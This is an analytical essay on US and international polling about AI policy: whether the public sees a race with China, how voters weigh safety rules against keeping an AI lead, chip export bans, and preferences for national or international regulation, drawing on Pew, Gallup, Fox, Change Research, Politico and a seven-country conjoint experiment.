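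Among Democrats, 35% said AI was not a race and 21% said winning was very important. The figures for Generation Z were 35% and 20%, but that group had only 122 respondents, so its margin of error is at least nine points.

Voters took a harder line on chips. In American Compass's sample, 58% would prohibit any sale of AI chips to China, 33% would allow only less advanced ones, and 9% would allow sales of the most advanced. Half of Democrats and two-thirds of Republicans supported the full ban. Respondents were given arguments for and against each policy, including that American companies could come to lead the Chinese market, so they had at least heard that a ban could mean lost sales. That loss would fall mainly on chip companies, however, and respondents were also told as fact that the United States was far ahead in chips.

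Survey respondents who opposed some or all exports then chose the argument they found most convincing. Among supporters of a full ban, 44% chose the danger of AI in the hands of an authoritarian regime, while fewer than one in five chose the argument that America is in a race and should build the biggest possible lead. Export controls also differ from the arms-race argument because they slow China down without requiring American developers to speed up, so a voter who supports them could support strict safety rules at home as well.

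By 66% to 12%, voters preferred that Trump seek more economic cooperation at his meeting with Xi rather than take a hard line that would separate the two economies. Even among respondents who took the confrontational position on China's status, its investments and chip exports, 55% wanted more cooperation and 24% wanted less.

None of these surveys made people choose between a US lead in AI and something they wanted for themselves. Other polls have, with mixed results. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety* (Swartz, 2026) reports majority support for stricter rules even if the United States might lose its lead. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) describes a public split over slowing down at the risk of falling behind.

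### Which country Americans think is ahead

Politicians who want to outrace China usually say that the United States is winning. Few Americans agree. In the Pew Research Center survey, 36% said China was more advanced in developing AI and 12% said the United States was. Another 18% thought the two were about equal, and 33% were not sure. The groups that most often saw China ahead were also the ones that cared less about leading:

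| Group | Leadership extremely or very important | China more advanced | US more advanced | About equal | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 43% | 36% | 12% | 18% | 33% |
| Republicans and leaners | 54% | 30% | 17% | 20% | 33% |
| Democrats and leaners | 34% | 43% | 9% | 16% | 32% |
| Men | 50% | 31% | 18% | 22% | 29% |
| Women | 36% | 41% | 7% | 14% | 37% |

So 54% of adults think China is level with the United States or ahead of it. That is good support for the part of premise 2 that calls China a close rival, and the true share who see it that way could be higher, since some of the 12% may think America is only slightly ahead. Support for the other part, that the two countries are in a race, depends on how the question is asked. Vigers and Lall report that 85% of respondents in the Gallup survey agreed that a global competition for the most advanced AI was under way, but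 that question did not offer an answer like American Compass's "not a race".

Another poll from June 2026 appears to contradict Pew. Public First, a British research firm, surveyed more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, and just over half of its American respondents saw the United States as the dominant AI power (Dahlkamp, 2026, *People around the world see a winner on AI*). Futurism gives the share as 51%, and Flanders-China's *China’s AI models lead the global race but lack in trust* reports that 24% of Americans named China.

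Pew's answer options explain part of the contrast. Half of its respondents said "about equal" or "not sure", and if most of them would name their own country when pressed, the share naming the US could easily rise from 12% to 51%. But the options can't explain why China's share was 12 points lower in the Public First poll, since removing the middle answers should raise that share or leave it unchanged. The wording probably matters too. Public First asked about "AI capability and innovation", according to The Next Web's *The world thinks China is winning the AI race*, whereas Pew asked only about developing AI, and the word "innovation" may make people think of Silicon Valley. The samples also differ. A sudden change of opinion is an unlikely explanation, because the two polls were so close together and Public First's *What does the public think about AI?* (2025) had already found that just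 over a quarter of Americans thought China led.

In both polls, many Americans think China is ahead, about one in four by the lower estimate. Gallup's spring 2025 survey worded the question differently again and did not mention China. Twenty-two percent said the United States was falling behind other countries in AI, 12% said it was moving ahead, 34% said it was keeping pace, and 32% did not know. In the Carnegie study, 63% said China had a technological advantage, including 52% of Republicans, but they may have been thinking of electric cars or factories as much as AI.

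Which country is ahead depends on what is counted, so people who call China more advanced are not necessarily misinformed. According to Stanford University's AI Index, the best American models still score slightly higher than the best Chinese ones (The Next Web), and the United States has a clear advantage in capital, infrastructure and chips, while China leads in patents, publications and robotics (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Pew found that chatbot users and non-users were equally likely to think China was ahead, at 36% each. Users were more likely than non-users to name the United States (16% against 9%), mainly because fewer of them were unsure.

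### Whether a Chinese lead would spur people or discourage them

"We are leading China by a lot," Trump said in June 2026, as Dahlkamp reported. His argument that slowing down would lose this lead depends on the United States having one. A voter who believes that China is already ahead has to reject premise 3 as he states it. She might still oppose any delay because it would keep the United States from catching up. Or she might decide that the race is lost and that the United States may as well take the time to make its AI safe.

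The 1957 launch of Sputnik, the Soviet satellite that shocked Americans into spending heavily on science and space, is the usual example of the first reaction. Commentators made the comparison again in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap and capable model. Issues & Insights' *A ‘Sputnik Moment’?* (2025) reports a poll taken soon afterwards in which a majority feared losing the AI lead to China and favoured more government investment. A single poll taken after the release cannot show that DeepSeek changed anyone's mind, and people can want public investment in AI for many other reasons.

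Gallup's question about weapons is better evidence that a rival's progress makes people want to compete. In a survey of 3,128 adults (a figure from Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them*, 2025), 39% supported American development of autonomous AI weapons and 48% opposed it. When respondents were asked to suppose that other countries had developed them first, support rose to 53% and opposition fell to 32%, Vigers and Lall report in *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts*. The Axios headline names China, but the question was about other nations in general. It also concerned a weapon that an enemy might use against Americans, and matching an enemy's weapon is more attractive than matching its chatbot or research model. Respondents were also reacting to a hypothetical and had not necessarily concluded that their country was behind.

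Americans also show signs of resignation. Only 15% were confident in 2025 that their country would have the most advanced AI in ten years, according to Semafor's *Americans less confident in leading AI than 1965 space race* (2025). In 1965, nearly half thought the United States was ahead of the Soviet Union in space, but judging who is ahead now is easier than forecasting ten years out. Low confidence also doesn't show what people want done about it. Dahlkamp suggests that the public may not be united in wanting to push ahead, citing growing pessimism about AI's effects on society. People with that concern might oppose a race even if they were sure the United States would win.

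In the Pew results, Democrats and women are more likely to think China leads in AI, yet they care less about American leadership. This pattern fits discouragement or indifference better than the idea that believing China is ahead makes people care more about the race. But comparisons between groups can mislead about individuals. Democrats who think China is ahead may care more about catching up than other Democrats do, even if Democrats tend to value the lead less whatever they think about China. People who care little about the race may also have no reason to resist the idea that China is winning, so their indifference may lead to the belief.

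Pew asked the same people both questions, so its data could show whether those who think China is ahead value leadership more or less than others in their party, but this would only establish a correlation. To measure the belief's effect, a pollster would have to give randomly chosen respondents evidence that China leads, give others evidence that the United States leads, and then ask both groups whether AI development should slow down. None of these surveys did this, so their results are compatible with the belief making voters more willing to slow down, less willing, or more willing in some cases and less in others.

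## Safety or speed when falling behind China is the stated price

Trade-off questions make people who want both slower AI and an American lead choose between the two. This makes them the most direct test of whether the public accepts premise 4, that losing the lead is worse than the dangers of speed. They are less useful for measuring belief in premise 3, that slowing down would mean losing the lead, because most of them ask respondents to assume it.

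Polls differ in how they describe the trade-off between AI safety and speed. Some questions mention only slower development, others present a lead over China as a benefit of speed, and a few add that choosing safety could put China ahead. Americans choose safety by about nine to one when the only stated downside is slower development, but they are divided when the question includes the risk that China could get ahead.

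### When the price is slower development

In spring 2025, Gallup asked adults whether the government should prioritize maintaining rules for AI safety and data security, "even if it means developing AI capabilities ...", or developing AI as fast as possible, even if that meant weakening those rules. Vigers and Lall report that 80% chose the rules, 9% chose speed and 11% were unsure. Support for the rules was 88% among Democrats and 79% among both Republicans and independents.

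Gallup's partner was the Special Competitive Studies Project, which Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, founded to strengthen American competitiveness in AI and other technologies. The sponsor had no obvious reason to bias the question towards regulation, but the wording still made the rules easy to choose. Neither option mentioned another country. "Maintain" implies that the rules already exist, so the speed option seems to take something away. Gallup also combined data security with AI safety and did not ask which rules people had in mind. Someone who worries about stolen medical records and has never heard of superintelligence would probably have chosen the rules.

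Of those who chose the rules, 30% trusted AI somewhat or fully to make fair decisions, compared with 56% of those who chose speed. Gallup's *SCSP American Priorities for AI* (2026), based on 3,152 adults interviewed in June 2026, found that trust in AI was low and largely unchanged, and that people were less optimistic about its effect on the economy and jobs. If distrust is part of the reason people want rules, the preference for rules over speed has probably not weakened much since 2025.

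Other polls also show that people will accept slower development for the sake of safety. Quinnipiac's 86% support for independent safety standards is one example, and *AI Governance*, a spring 2026 survey by the AI policy nonprofit Fathom, is another. Fathom had respondents rate twenty principles for a good future with AI, then reworded the principles to include a drawback. Support barely changed. Eighty-six percent still rated verification important "even if it slows innovation", and 87% said the same of accountability even if it created liability risks for companies. These drawbacks would do respondents little harm, since companies would bear the liability and few people would notice if an innovation arrived late.

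### Believing in the race and choosing the rules anyway

Gallup's figures also show that most people who think there is a race still choose the rules. In Vigers and Lall's summary, 85% agreed that "global competition for the most advanced AI is already underway". The summary does not give the share who held both views, but the minimum can be calculated from the shares who held each one.

Twenty percent of adults did not choose the rules. Suppose all of them were among the 85% who saw a global competition. That would leave 85 − 20 = 65% of adults who saw the competition and chose the rules. If some of the 20% were instead among the people who saw no competition, the overlap would be larger, up to a maximum of 80%. For any two shares A and B of the same sample,

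overlap ≥ A + B − 100%

The same formula works for the 79% who called it important that the United States have more advanced AI than other countries. At least 59% of adults (79 + 80 − 100) must have held that view and also chosen the rules, which is about three-quarters of those who held it. At least 44% must have held all three views (85 + 79 + 80 − 200). These minimums assume that Gallup asked the same people all three questions, and rounding and sampling error could move each by a few points.

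So most people who accept a version of premise 1 or premise 2 do not accept the conclusion of the arms-race argument. The calculation does not show that 65% of Americans would let China win, because someone can see a competition under way, believe their country can safely go more slowly, and choose the rules without thinking they have given anything up.

### When a lead is the reward for speed

A June 2024 AI Policy Institute poll of 1,040 Americans, published by TIME, was an early one that mentioned the race with other countries in the question itself. It was conducted well before the present generation of AI systems. Seventy-five percent of Democrats and the same share of Republicans preferred "taking a careful controlled approach" to "moving forward on AI as fast as possible" in order to be the first country with extremely powerful AI.

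The careful approach in that question meant preventing the release of tools that terrorists and foreign adversaries could use against the United States, so it offered respondents national security and they gave up only being first. Another question in the poll named China. Half of voters wanted the United States to use its advantage to stop any country from building a powerful AI system, by enforcing safety restrictions and testing requirements, while 23 percent wanted it to build one as fast as possible to outpace China. TIME took these results to mean that a large majority doubted the case for racing ahead. But under the restrictive option, America was ahead and able to hold every other country back, so nobody who chose it had to accept a Chinese lead.

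Support for caution was 25 points lower in the question about China, but support for speed was no higher. At most about a quarter of respondents could have chosen speed in the first question, while in the second 23% chose it and another 27% picked neither side. Some respondents may have found the second question hard to follow, since it asked them to imagine the United States policing the whole world's AI.

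In December 2025, Fox News asked a simpler question of 1,001 registered voters drawn at random from a national voter file. According to Balara, eight in ten favoured a careful approach to manage potential risks to the United States, and two in ten preferred rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China. This is the clearest evidence that merely mentioning China does not divide the public. But like the institute's questions, this one presented staying ahead of China as a benefit of speed, so voters could choose caution while believing that the United States would stay ahead anyway.

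In May 2026 the same pollsters asked voters what AI regulation should put first, without naming a rival. Balara reports that 80% chose protecting the public interest and 19% chose promoting innovation, nearly the same split as in December. The results may be similar because Americans value promoting innovation and competing with China about equally. Ortutay and Sanders report that in the autumn AP-NORC poll, about half of adults said it was highly important for the government to promote innovation, and slightly fewer said the same of competing with China.

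The two Fox polls had matching totals but opposite age patterns. In May, when the alternative was innovation, 88% of voters aged 65 and over chose to protect the public, compared with 66% of voters under 30. In December, when the alternative was staying ahead of China, older voters were more likely than younger ones to choose speed. Pew found that older Americans care much more about leading in AI, so the mention of China may have drawn some of them away from caution while younger voters moved toward it. The questions also differed in other ways, with one asking about developing AI and the other about regulating it.

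The AI Policy Institute used similar wording in a June 2026 poll. It told voters that some leaders wanted the government to help American companies innovate quickly and "stay ahead of foreign competitors", while others worried about national security risks from unreviewed models. Voters preferred safety review to a focus on AI opportunity by 69% to 19%. Republicans preferred it by 62% to 23% and Democrats by 74% to 18%.

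The AI Policy Institute's report on this survey finds majorities of 59% to 78% across eight wordings of the oversight question. It also describes the sceptics' case, including the fear that premature rules would "cede strategic ground to China", but none of the eight wordings includes that objection. The survey did include it in the question on shared international safety standards, which got 55% support, the lowest for any proposal that voters could simply support or oppose. That proposal was also the only one that involved sharing standards with foreign governments, so the China argument may not be the reason its support was lower.

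### When a lead is the price of safety

Change Research, an online polling firm, included a possible downside of stricter AI regulation in the safety option of two surveys. In March 2025, a majority of the 2,299 registered voters it surveyed preferred stricter domestic rules even if those rules made American companies less competitive globally. The April 2026 survey of 2,702 voters named China. Swartz reports in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* that a majority again preferred stricter regulation, "even if it means potentially ceding the lead in AI to China".

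That wording comes close to a fair test of premise 4 because it names China and presents falling behind as a consequence of choosing safety. Majorities in the March 2025 survey also supported keeping America's lead and slowing China's AI development, so indifference to the competition doesn't explain these voters' support for rules. Swartz concludes that they care about both safety and staying ahead of China, and that most choose safety when the two conflict.

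The article gives no percentages for either trade-off question, and Change Research keeps its detailed tables behind a registration page. It is therefore unclear whether the arms-race argument has nearly as many supporters as opponents, as it would if the majority were 52%, or is clearly a minority view, as it would be at 70%. The article also describes the party results without percentages. In 2025, stricter rules had majority support in every party. In 2026, Swartz describes a clear partisan difference and says that more Republicans want regulation than oppose it, which could mean a majority or only a plurality. Republicans may have become less supportive of regulation during the year, or the mention of China may have put some of them off.

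Politico's poll of more than 2,000 adults in September 2026 produced the least favourable result for safety. According to Goddard, 63% said there was a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but respondents were "split on whether it's acceptable to slow down and potentially fall behind" to reduce that risk. Many, particularly Trump's voters, prioritised staying ahead of other countries, including China.

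The same poll asked about a pause without mentioning China. In *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, Landymore (2026) reports that 48% thought AI was now advanced enough that development should pause. Among people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024, 58% wanted a pause and 28% wanted to continue because of AI's potential benefits. Among Trump voters, 44% wanted a pause and 40% wanted to continue.

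Trump voters leaned slightly towards stopping when the alternative was AI's benefits, but towards keeping the lead when stopping meant falling behind China. Landymore reports that 60% of Trump voters and 70% of Harris voters saw at least a moderate chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity, and that 17% of each group were almost certain of it. The two groups differed more over what to do than over the danger, and the lead over China seems to be part of the reason.

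The published totals support only a weak version of the claim that many Americans expect AI to kill everyone and want to press on regardless. If 45% of respondents, for instance, found slowing down unacceptable, the overlap formula would guarantee only that at least 63 + 45 − 100 = 8% both saw a real possibility of destruction and rejected the slowdown. Most of those who rejected it could be people who think the danger is imaginary.

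### Why the answers run from lopsided to divided

The table lists the main trade-off questions, from the mildest statement of the price to the plainest.

| Poll | Reported by | Stated drawback of safety | Stated reward for speed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, spring 2025 | Vigers and Lall | Slower development | Faster development | 80% safety, 9% speed, 11% unsure |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2024 | TIME | None | Being the first country with extremely powerful AI | 75% for care in both parties |
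| AI Policy Institute, June 2024 | TIME | None | Outpacing China | 50% restrictions, 23% speed |
| Fox News, December 2025 | Balara | None | Staying ahead of countries like China | 8 in 10 careful, 2 in 10 rapid |
| Change Research, March 2025 | Swartz | American companies less competitive | None | Majority for stricter rules |
| Change Research, April 2026 | Swartz | Possibly ceding the lead to China | None | Majority for stricter rules |
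| Politico, September 2026 | Goddard | Possibly falling behind | None | Split |

Naming China cannot explain the pattern by itself. Fox and Change Research both named it, yet eight in ten respondents favored caution in the Fox poll and a majority did in the Change Research poll. Naming China probably has some effect, though. In a poll by America's New Majority Project, a conservative group, support for developing AI as quickly as possible rose by 14 points, but only to 33%, after respondents considered the threat of Chinese leadership.

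It seems to matter more whether people think the safety option means giving something up. In *Views of AI and data centers*, Navigator Research, a progressive polling project, tested two replies to the argument that the country needs data centres to compete with nations like China. One reply was to keep building them but protect consumers and the environment and make technology companies pay their fair share. It beat the China argument by 44 points. The other reply, which meant giving up some data centres, was to slow or stop construction, and it won by only 4 points. The second reply also contained a jab at "tech billionaires", which may have put off some moderate voters, but that phrase probably doesn't explain the whole 40-point difference.

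Commenting on the AI Policy Institute's 2024 poll, Daniel Colson, who runs the institute, told TIME that voters did not see stopping AI as an option but thought it risky to give the industry free rein, and that most wanted a "third way". Guardrails are very popular when a question presents them as that third way. Questions that tie safety to falling behind China deliberately remove that option.

The Gallup and Fathom results show that mentioning a drawback to safety does not by itself divide people, and Fathom's survey suggests which drawbacks do. In a question that mentioned no drawback, 83% supported slowing the development of artificial general intelligence, AI that would match people across most tasks, until its risks are better understood. When the choice was between international coordination and full American control over the country's AI, coordination led by only 49% to 41%. Fathom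 reports that the closest results in the whole survey all concerned American leadership, national control or commercial competition. The same sample answered all these questions in the same season, so timing and choice of panel cannot explain the difference. But the coordination question also involved foreign governments, and some people who support slowing down may object to doing so under an international arrangement. Fathom overstates its results when it says the public wants safeguards but not "at the cost of speed", since 86% had accepted slower innovation.

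Offering a "not sure" option changes the headline numbers, but the result is lopsided either way. In Gallup's survey, 11% were unsure, while nearly everyone in the Fox poll chose one of its two answers. If Gallup's unsure respondents had been made to choose and had split evenly, the result would have been about 85% to 15%. If all of them had picked speed, it would have been 80% to 20%, the same as in the Fox poll. Speed did about 11 points better in the Fox poll than in Gallup's, and the missing "not sure" option could explain the entire difference, with no effect from the mention of China.

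People might answer very differently if told that China would certainly overtake the United States, but neither poll tested this. Change Research wrote of "potentially" ceding the lead, and Politico's wording in Goddard has the same qualifier. A difference in certainty therefore cannot explain why one poll found a majority for safety and the other a split.

The date of Politico's poll is a more awkward factor. Politico polled in September, the month when Amodei called for a slower pace and Trump answered that it would help China, so Trump's voters had just heard their president take a side. But Quinnipiac published its poll two weeks after Politico's and found 86% support for safety standards. It also found 73% very or somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival. The events of September did not make Americans unwilling to accept slower AI in general, but they could still have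 made Republicans less willing to accept it when the question mentioned foreign rivals.

The parties had begun to diverge before September. In January 2025 the AI Policy Institute asked 1,228 people to choose between no regulation and a temporary ban on larger AI systems. Its *AIPI Toplines* show that 47% of Democrats and 48% of Republicans chose the ban. When the institute asked nearly the same question in June 2026, support had risen to 73% among Democrats and 56% among Republicans. The share of all respondents who wanted no regulation barely changed, from 18% to 17%, while "not sure" fell from 34% to 19%. Most people who were unsure in early 2025 seem to have moved toward restriction, Democrats much more often than Republicans. The later survey covered only likely voters and described the banned systems as "more powerful" rather than "larger", but these changes are unlikely to explain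 a rise of 26 points among Democrats and 8 among Republicans.

Change Research and Politico both stated the loss plainly but got different answers. Change Research asked about stricter regulation, while Politico asked about slowing down, a more drastic step that fewer people may accept. Change Research also interviewed registered voters, while Politico interviewed adults, and the polls were five months apart. No pair of surveys differs in only one of these respects. The underlying percentages could also be closer than "split" and "majority" suggest.

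### How much danger, and how large a loss

Even the plainest of these questions leaves out most of the information needed to judge premise 4. None specifies how far behind China the United States would be or for how long. A voter who imagines American chatbots trailing Chinese ones for six months is weighing a very different outcome from the permanent dictatorship that Aschenbrenner fears. The questions also don't specify how much stricter rules would reduce the chance of a disaster, which might be by half or hardly at all.

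Suppose that slowing down lowers the chance of an AI catastrophe by some amount and raises the chance of a Chinese lead by another. Someone who simply weighs the two outcomes by their probabilities should choose the slowdown when

(fall in the chance of catastrophe) × (badness of catastrophe) > (rise in the chance of a Chinese lead) × (badness of a Chinese lead)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a slowdown reduces the chance of catastrophe from 10% to 5% but raises the chance of a Chinese lead from 20% to 60%. The slowdown is then worth it for anyone who thinks a catastrophe is more than 8 times as bad as a Chinese lead (0.40 / 0.05 = 8). People who think of a catastrophe as the end of humanity would consider it far more than 8 times as bad.

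Suppose China would build the dangerous systems anyway, so an American slowdown would reduce the chance of catastrophe only from 10% to 9%. The bar rises to 40. Someone with the same values and the same fear of AI might now reject the slowdown because it would add so little safety. This could explain why some people in Politico's poll see a real possibility of destruction but still refuse to fall behind. They could hold both views without ranking national pride above survival if they accept premise 5, that no agreement would restrain China, and conclude that slowing down alone would put China ahead without making anyone much safer.

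A refusal to slow down is therefore, on its own, weak evidence for premise 4. It would be stronger evidence if respondents still refused after a pollster told them that China would slow down too, or that the slowdown would definitely prevent a disaster.

### Whether anyone has tested the belief that rules cost the lead

None of these polls includes a direct question about whether people believe premise 3. The "even if" wording tells respondents to suppose that safety would mean falling behind China, but it can't make them believe it. Those who think good rules would preserve the American lead can choose the safety option and dismiss the stated tradeoff as a politician's exaggeration.

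A made-up example shows how much this could distort the results. Suppose 40% of the public believe that strict rules would hand the lead to China, and half of them choose the rules anyway. The other 60% don't believe it, and nine in ten of them choose the rules. The poll would then show 74% for safety (20 + 54), and a newspaper might report that three in four Americans would give up the lead. But only 20% of the public chose safety while believing that it would mean losing the lead. The other 54% rejected premise 3, which also counts against the arms-race argument, but for a different reason.

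The AI Policy Institute came closest to testing this choice in January 2025, when it described two kinds of intervention that "could help the US retain a lead over China on AI" and asked which people preferred. Forty-five percent chose export controls and security requirements to restrict China's ability to develop powerful AI quickly, 25% chose subsidies and less regulation to speed up American development, and 30% were not sure. The parties hardly differed, with 27% of Republicans and 22% of Democrats preferring subsidies and less regulation.

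Even when the stated goal was to beat China, only one in four preferred the method that the arms-race argument recommends. More than one in four may believe premise 3, however, because respondents were told that both methods could work and asked which they preferred. Someone could think that regulation slows companies down and still prefer to obstruct China. The "security requirements" in the winning option were also meant to slow China, not to impose safety tests that might delay an American product, so a person could support them and still want very light rules at home.

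Pollsters can easily attach national advantage to the opposite side of the debate, as the AI Policy Institute did in June 2026. It asked voters which of two goals in AI policy they put first: keeping powerful AI away from America's enemies and "maintaining America's strategic advantage", or giving developers the freedom to innovate and bring AI's benefits to the public. The first goal won by 71% to 17%, with support from 77% of Democrats and 74% of Republicans. Trump and the companies that oppose regulation treat developers' freedom as the source of the strategic advantage. Most voters in this poll were at least willing to choose the advantage over that freedom when the question set one against the other.

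Fathom advises people who want regulation to present trust and accountability as a competitive advantage. In effect, this means disputing premise 3 instead of asking voters to accept a loss. It may well be good advice, since support for safety is much higher when it seems to require no sacrifice. But it would not show whether voters accept premise 4, because people who no longer believe that safety means falling behind China are not deciding whether to accept that tradeoff.

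A survey could test premises 3 and 4 separately by adding one question. Before presenting the trade-off, it would ask respondents how likely they think it is that strict safety rules would make the United States lose its lead. The share who think this unlikely would measure how many reject premise 3, and the trade-off answers of those who think it likely would be the evidence on premise 4.

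## Whether rules should be national or international

People who choose safety over speed may still want their own government to write the rules. That matters for premise 5 of the arms-race argument, because a public that wanted only national rules would give its leaders little reason to seek an agreement with China.

Pollsters use "international" to mean different things. Some ask whether countries should set rules together instead of each on its own. Others ask whether people trust a multinational body to set the rules, or whether their country should coordinate with its allies, which may leave out China. An American could believe that only worldwide rules would work, distrust any world body that administered them, and settle for a pact with Britain and Japan.

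### Approving of international rules and preferring them

Most people in almost every country support international AI rules when surveys ask about them separately from national rules. The University of Melbourne and the consulting firm KPMG (2025) asked people in 47 countries who should regulate AI, and 76% agreed that international laws and regulation should. Agreement ranged from 60% to 86% across countries.

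But respondents could agree with as many answers as they liked. Seventy-one percent also backed joint regulation by industry, governments and regulators, 69% backed their own government or existing regulators, 65% backed the industry itself, and 64% backed a new independent regulator. The shares add up to 345%, so the average respondent endorsed more than three of the five answers. At least 45% (76 + 69 − 100) must have endorsed both international law and their own government. International law's seven-point lead is therefore weak evidence of which people would choose if they could have only one. And 83% did not know of any law or policy on AI in their own country, so many people endorsed national rules without a clear idea of what they were.

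### An experiment that makes people choose

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, report a conjoint experiment that made people choose between imaginary proposals for regulating AI. In December 2025 the survey company Dynata interviewed 14,239 adults from its opt-in panels, at least 2,000 each in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each respondent compared nine pairs of proposals, three each for the workplace, policing and warfare.

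The researchers randomly varied three features of each proposal. Its purpose was either to make people safer from AI harms or to strengthen technological innovation. Either government authorities or technology firms would develop the rules. The rules would be either national, with each country setting its own, or international, with many countries agreeing on them. Respondents picked the proposal they preferred in each pair and rated both from 1 to 7.

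The main result for each feature is its marginal mean, which is the share of proposals with that feature that respondents chose, averaged over everything else that varied. Respondents chose one proposal from each pair, so the average is 50%. They chose proposals for safety about 56% of the time and proposals for innovation about 44%, a gap of about 12 points. They chose international proposals about 51.5% of the time and national ones about 48.5%, a gap of 2.9 points, which is about a quarter of the gap between safety and innovation.

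Marginal means make preferences look weaker than they are, because in three out of seven pairs both proposals had the same value of a given feature. When both were international, an international proposal had to win and an international proposal had to lose, whatever the respondent thought. Taking out those pairs gives the win rate when the two proposals differed on that feature:

win rate = 50 + (marginal mean − 50) / (4/7)

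When an international proposal was matched directly against a national one, it won about 53% of the time. The equivalent figure for safety was about 61%.

That is 53% of choices, and the share of people who prefer international rules could differ. Someone who always puts safety first will choose by whether the rules are national or international only when both proposals have the same purpose, so a small gap can hide a real preference that matters less to people than safety. The same gap could also arise if a minority strongly prefers international rules and many others don't care.

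Lundgren and Tallberg estimate that a proposal for international safety rules developed by governments wins about 59% of the time. Making the rules national lowers that by about three points. Keeping them international but changing their purpose to innovation lowers it by more than twelve, to below 50%. The least popular combination, national rules for innovation that firms write themselves, wins about 41% of the time. Lundgren and Tallberg compare it to the current American approach, and conclude that the policies of the major powers are "systematically misaligned with citizen demand". Their data support that conclusion much better for the purpose of the rules than for whether they are national or international.

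Making a proposal international raised its average rating by 0.06 points on a seven-point scale, and even the less popular versions of each feature scored above the midpoint, so people who preferred international rules rarely rejected national ones.

The result does not show support for a treaty either. In half of the international proposals, technology firms would develop the rules, so those proposals could have described a voluntary code that companies adopted in many countries. Lundgren and Tallberg found no clear sign that people liked international rules more when governments developed them. No proposal mentioned inspectors, penalties or a rival that might cheat.

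### Where the preference is stronger

The preference for international rules was 5.0 points in warfare, 2.2 in the workplace and 1.6 in policing. Lundgren and Tallberg attribute the difference to military AI's cross-border effects, which seems sensible, since a police force's use of face recognition mostly affects people in one country. But some of the extra support may come from the introduction to the warfare questions, which mentioned arms races and the international laws of war, while the other two introductions mentioned nothing international. None of the three subjects was the development of the most powerful AI systems, for which the case for common rules is different.

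The preference for international rules was also 2.8 points larger in the last of the three blocks of questions than in the first, a change about as large as the average gap. Respondents may have come to like the idea more as they thought about it, or they may have been getting tired, but in either case few of them can have started with a settled view.

About 61% of respondents passed a demanding attention check, which told them to ignore a question about news sources and tick two particular answers. When Lundgren and Tallberg dropped everyone who failed, preferences became slightly stronger, as expected if careless answers add noise. Weighting is a bigger concern in Britain, India and South Africa. The panels there included few people with little education, and some respondents count more than sixteen times as much as the average respondent, which makes the estimates for those countries imprecise.

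### Seven publics

The seven-country average combines publics that disagree. The table gives the gap for each feature in percentage points. A minus sign means people preferred the opposite, and the last column gives the 95% range for the gap between international and national rules.

| Country | Safety over innovation | Governments over firms | International over national | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
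| South Africa | 14.2 | −3.0 | 7.0 | 3.9 to 10.1 |
| India | 3.0 | 1.6 | 5.4 | 2.6 to 8.2 |
| Brazil | 9.3 | −2.6 | 4.6 | 3.0 to 6.2 |
| Germany | 21.0 | 5.7 | 4.2 | 2.9 to 5.5 |
| United Kingdom | 22.2 | 5.2 | 3.4 | 0.5 to 6.2 |
| United States | 16.8 | 2.8 | 0.4 | −0.9 to 1.7 |
| China | 1.3 | 10.5 | −4.0 | −5.4 to −2.7 |

In this experiment, respondents in five countries, including Germany and Brazil, preferred international rules, Americans showed no clear preference, and Chinese respondents preferred national rules. The results therefore don't support a general claim that "the public" wants global governance. American and Chinese companies build the most advanced systems, and a worldwide regime could do little without those two countries.

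The overall figure also depends on giving South Africa the same weight as China. If countries were weighted by population, India and China would largely cancel each other out, and the average preference for international rules would fall from about three points to about one.

The range for the United States rules out an average preference of more than about two points for either national or international rules. A politician who said that American voters insist on national rules would also be wrong. But the same Americans preferred safety to innovation as the aim of AI rules by nearly 17 points.

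An average of zero can mean that most people are indifferent or that two opposing groups balance each other. Lundgren and Tallberg also asked whether respondents' countries should work with others on global problems even if that meant giving up some national sovereignty. In the combined sample from all seven countries, those who agreed clearly preferred international AI rules, while those who disagreed showed almost no preference. Americans' answers to that question were more evenly spread than those of Brazilians or Indians, who mostly favoured cooperation. This could explain part of the American result, but since those who disagreed in the combined sample were close to neutral on AI rules, it's not obvious that the United States has a large group that firmly prefers national ones. Left-right ideology made little difference to these preferences.

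Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people in the leading AI powers have less to gain from sharing control, much as opinion on trade and the environment reflects a country's competitive position. The idea is hard to test because the sample includes only two leading powers. Germany, Britain and India also rank among the world's top ten AI countries, and people there preferred international rules. China and the United States differ from the others in many ways besides AI, and Chinese respondents may have been reluctant to favor foreign involvement over their own government's authority.

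The Chinese preference for national rules is also mild. Chinese respondents favoured governments over firms so strongly that they still chose an international safety proposal about 54% of the time when governments developed it, compared with about 58% for the national version. This is consistent with KPMG's survey, in which at least 60% of people in every country, including China and the United States, approved of international laws when they did not have to choose between national and international ones.

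### Trust in a multinational body

People can want common rules for AI but distrust every institution that might administer them. The European Union is the best-known multinational body that already regulates AI. Pew Research Center's *Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI* (2025) reports that, across 25 countries, a median of 53% trusted the EU to regulate AI effectively, compared with 37% for the United States and 27% for China. Trust in the EU was higher in its member countries (a median of 54%) than in the other countries surveyed (48%).

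People trusted their own governments to regulate AI about as much as they trusted the EU. Pew Research Center's *Trust in own country to regulate use of AI*, which covers the same countries, reports a median of 55%, with a range from 22% in Greece to 89% in India. Trusting one's own government does not seem to rule out wanting international rules. Indians and South Africans had the strongest preference for international rules in Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment, even though about two-thirds or more of South Africans, and even more Indians, trusted their own country in Pew's survey. The EU is also an imperfect stand-in for a world body because neither the United States nor China belongs to it.

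RAND's 2025 survey provides the most detailed evidence on Americans' views. Sargent and colleagues first asked how important it was that a responsible entity monitor and oversee the most capable AI systems. Seventy-eight percent of respondents gave a score of 6 or more out of 10, and 48% gave a 10. The researchers then asked whom respondents would trust most "to manage and operate" increasingly capable systems. The options were the US government, a foreign government, private firms, a public-private partnership, a multinational partnership, no oversight and "none of the above".

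"None of the above" was the most common answer. Sargent and colleagues treat it as having no opinion, which is plausible because respondents had no "don't know" option. But some may have trusted nobody on the list. Among those who chose another answer, more than half picked either a multinational or a public-private partnership.

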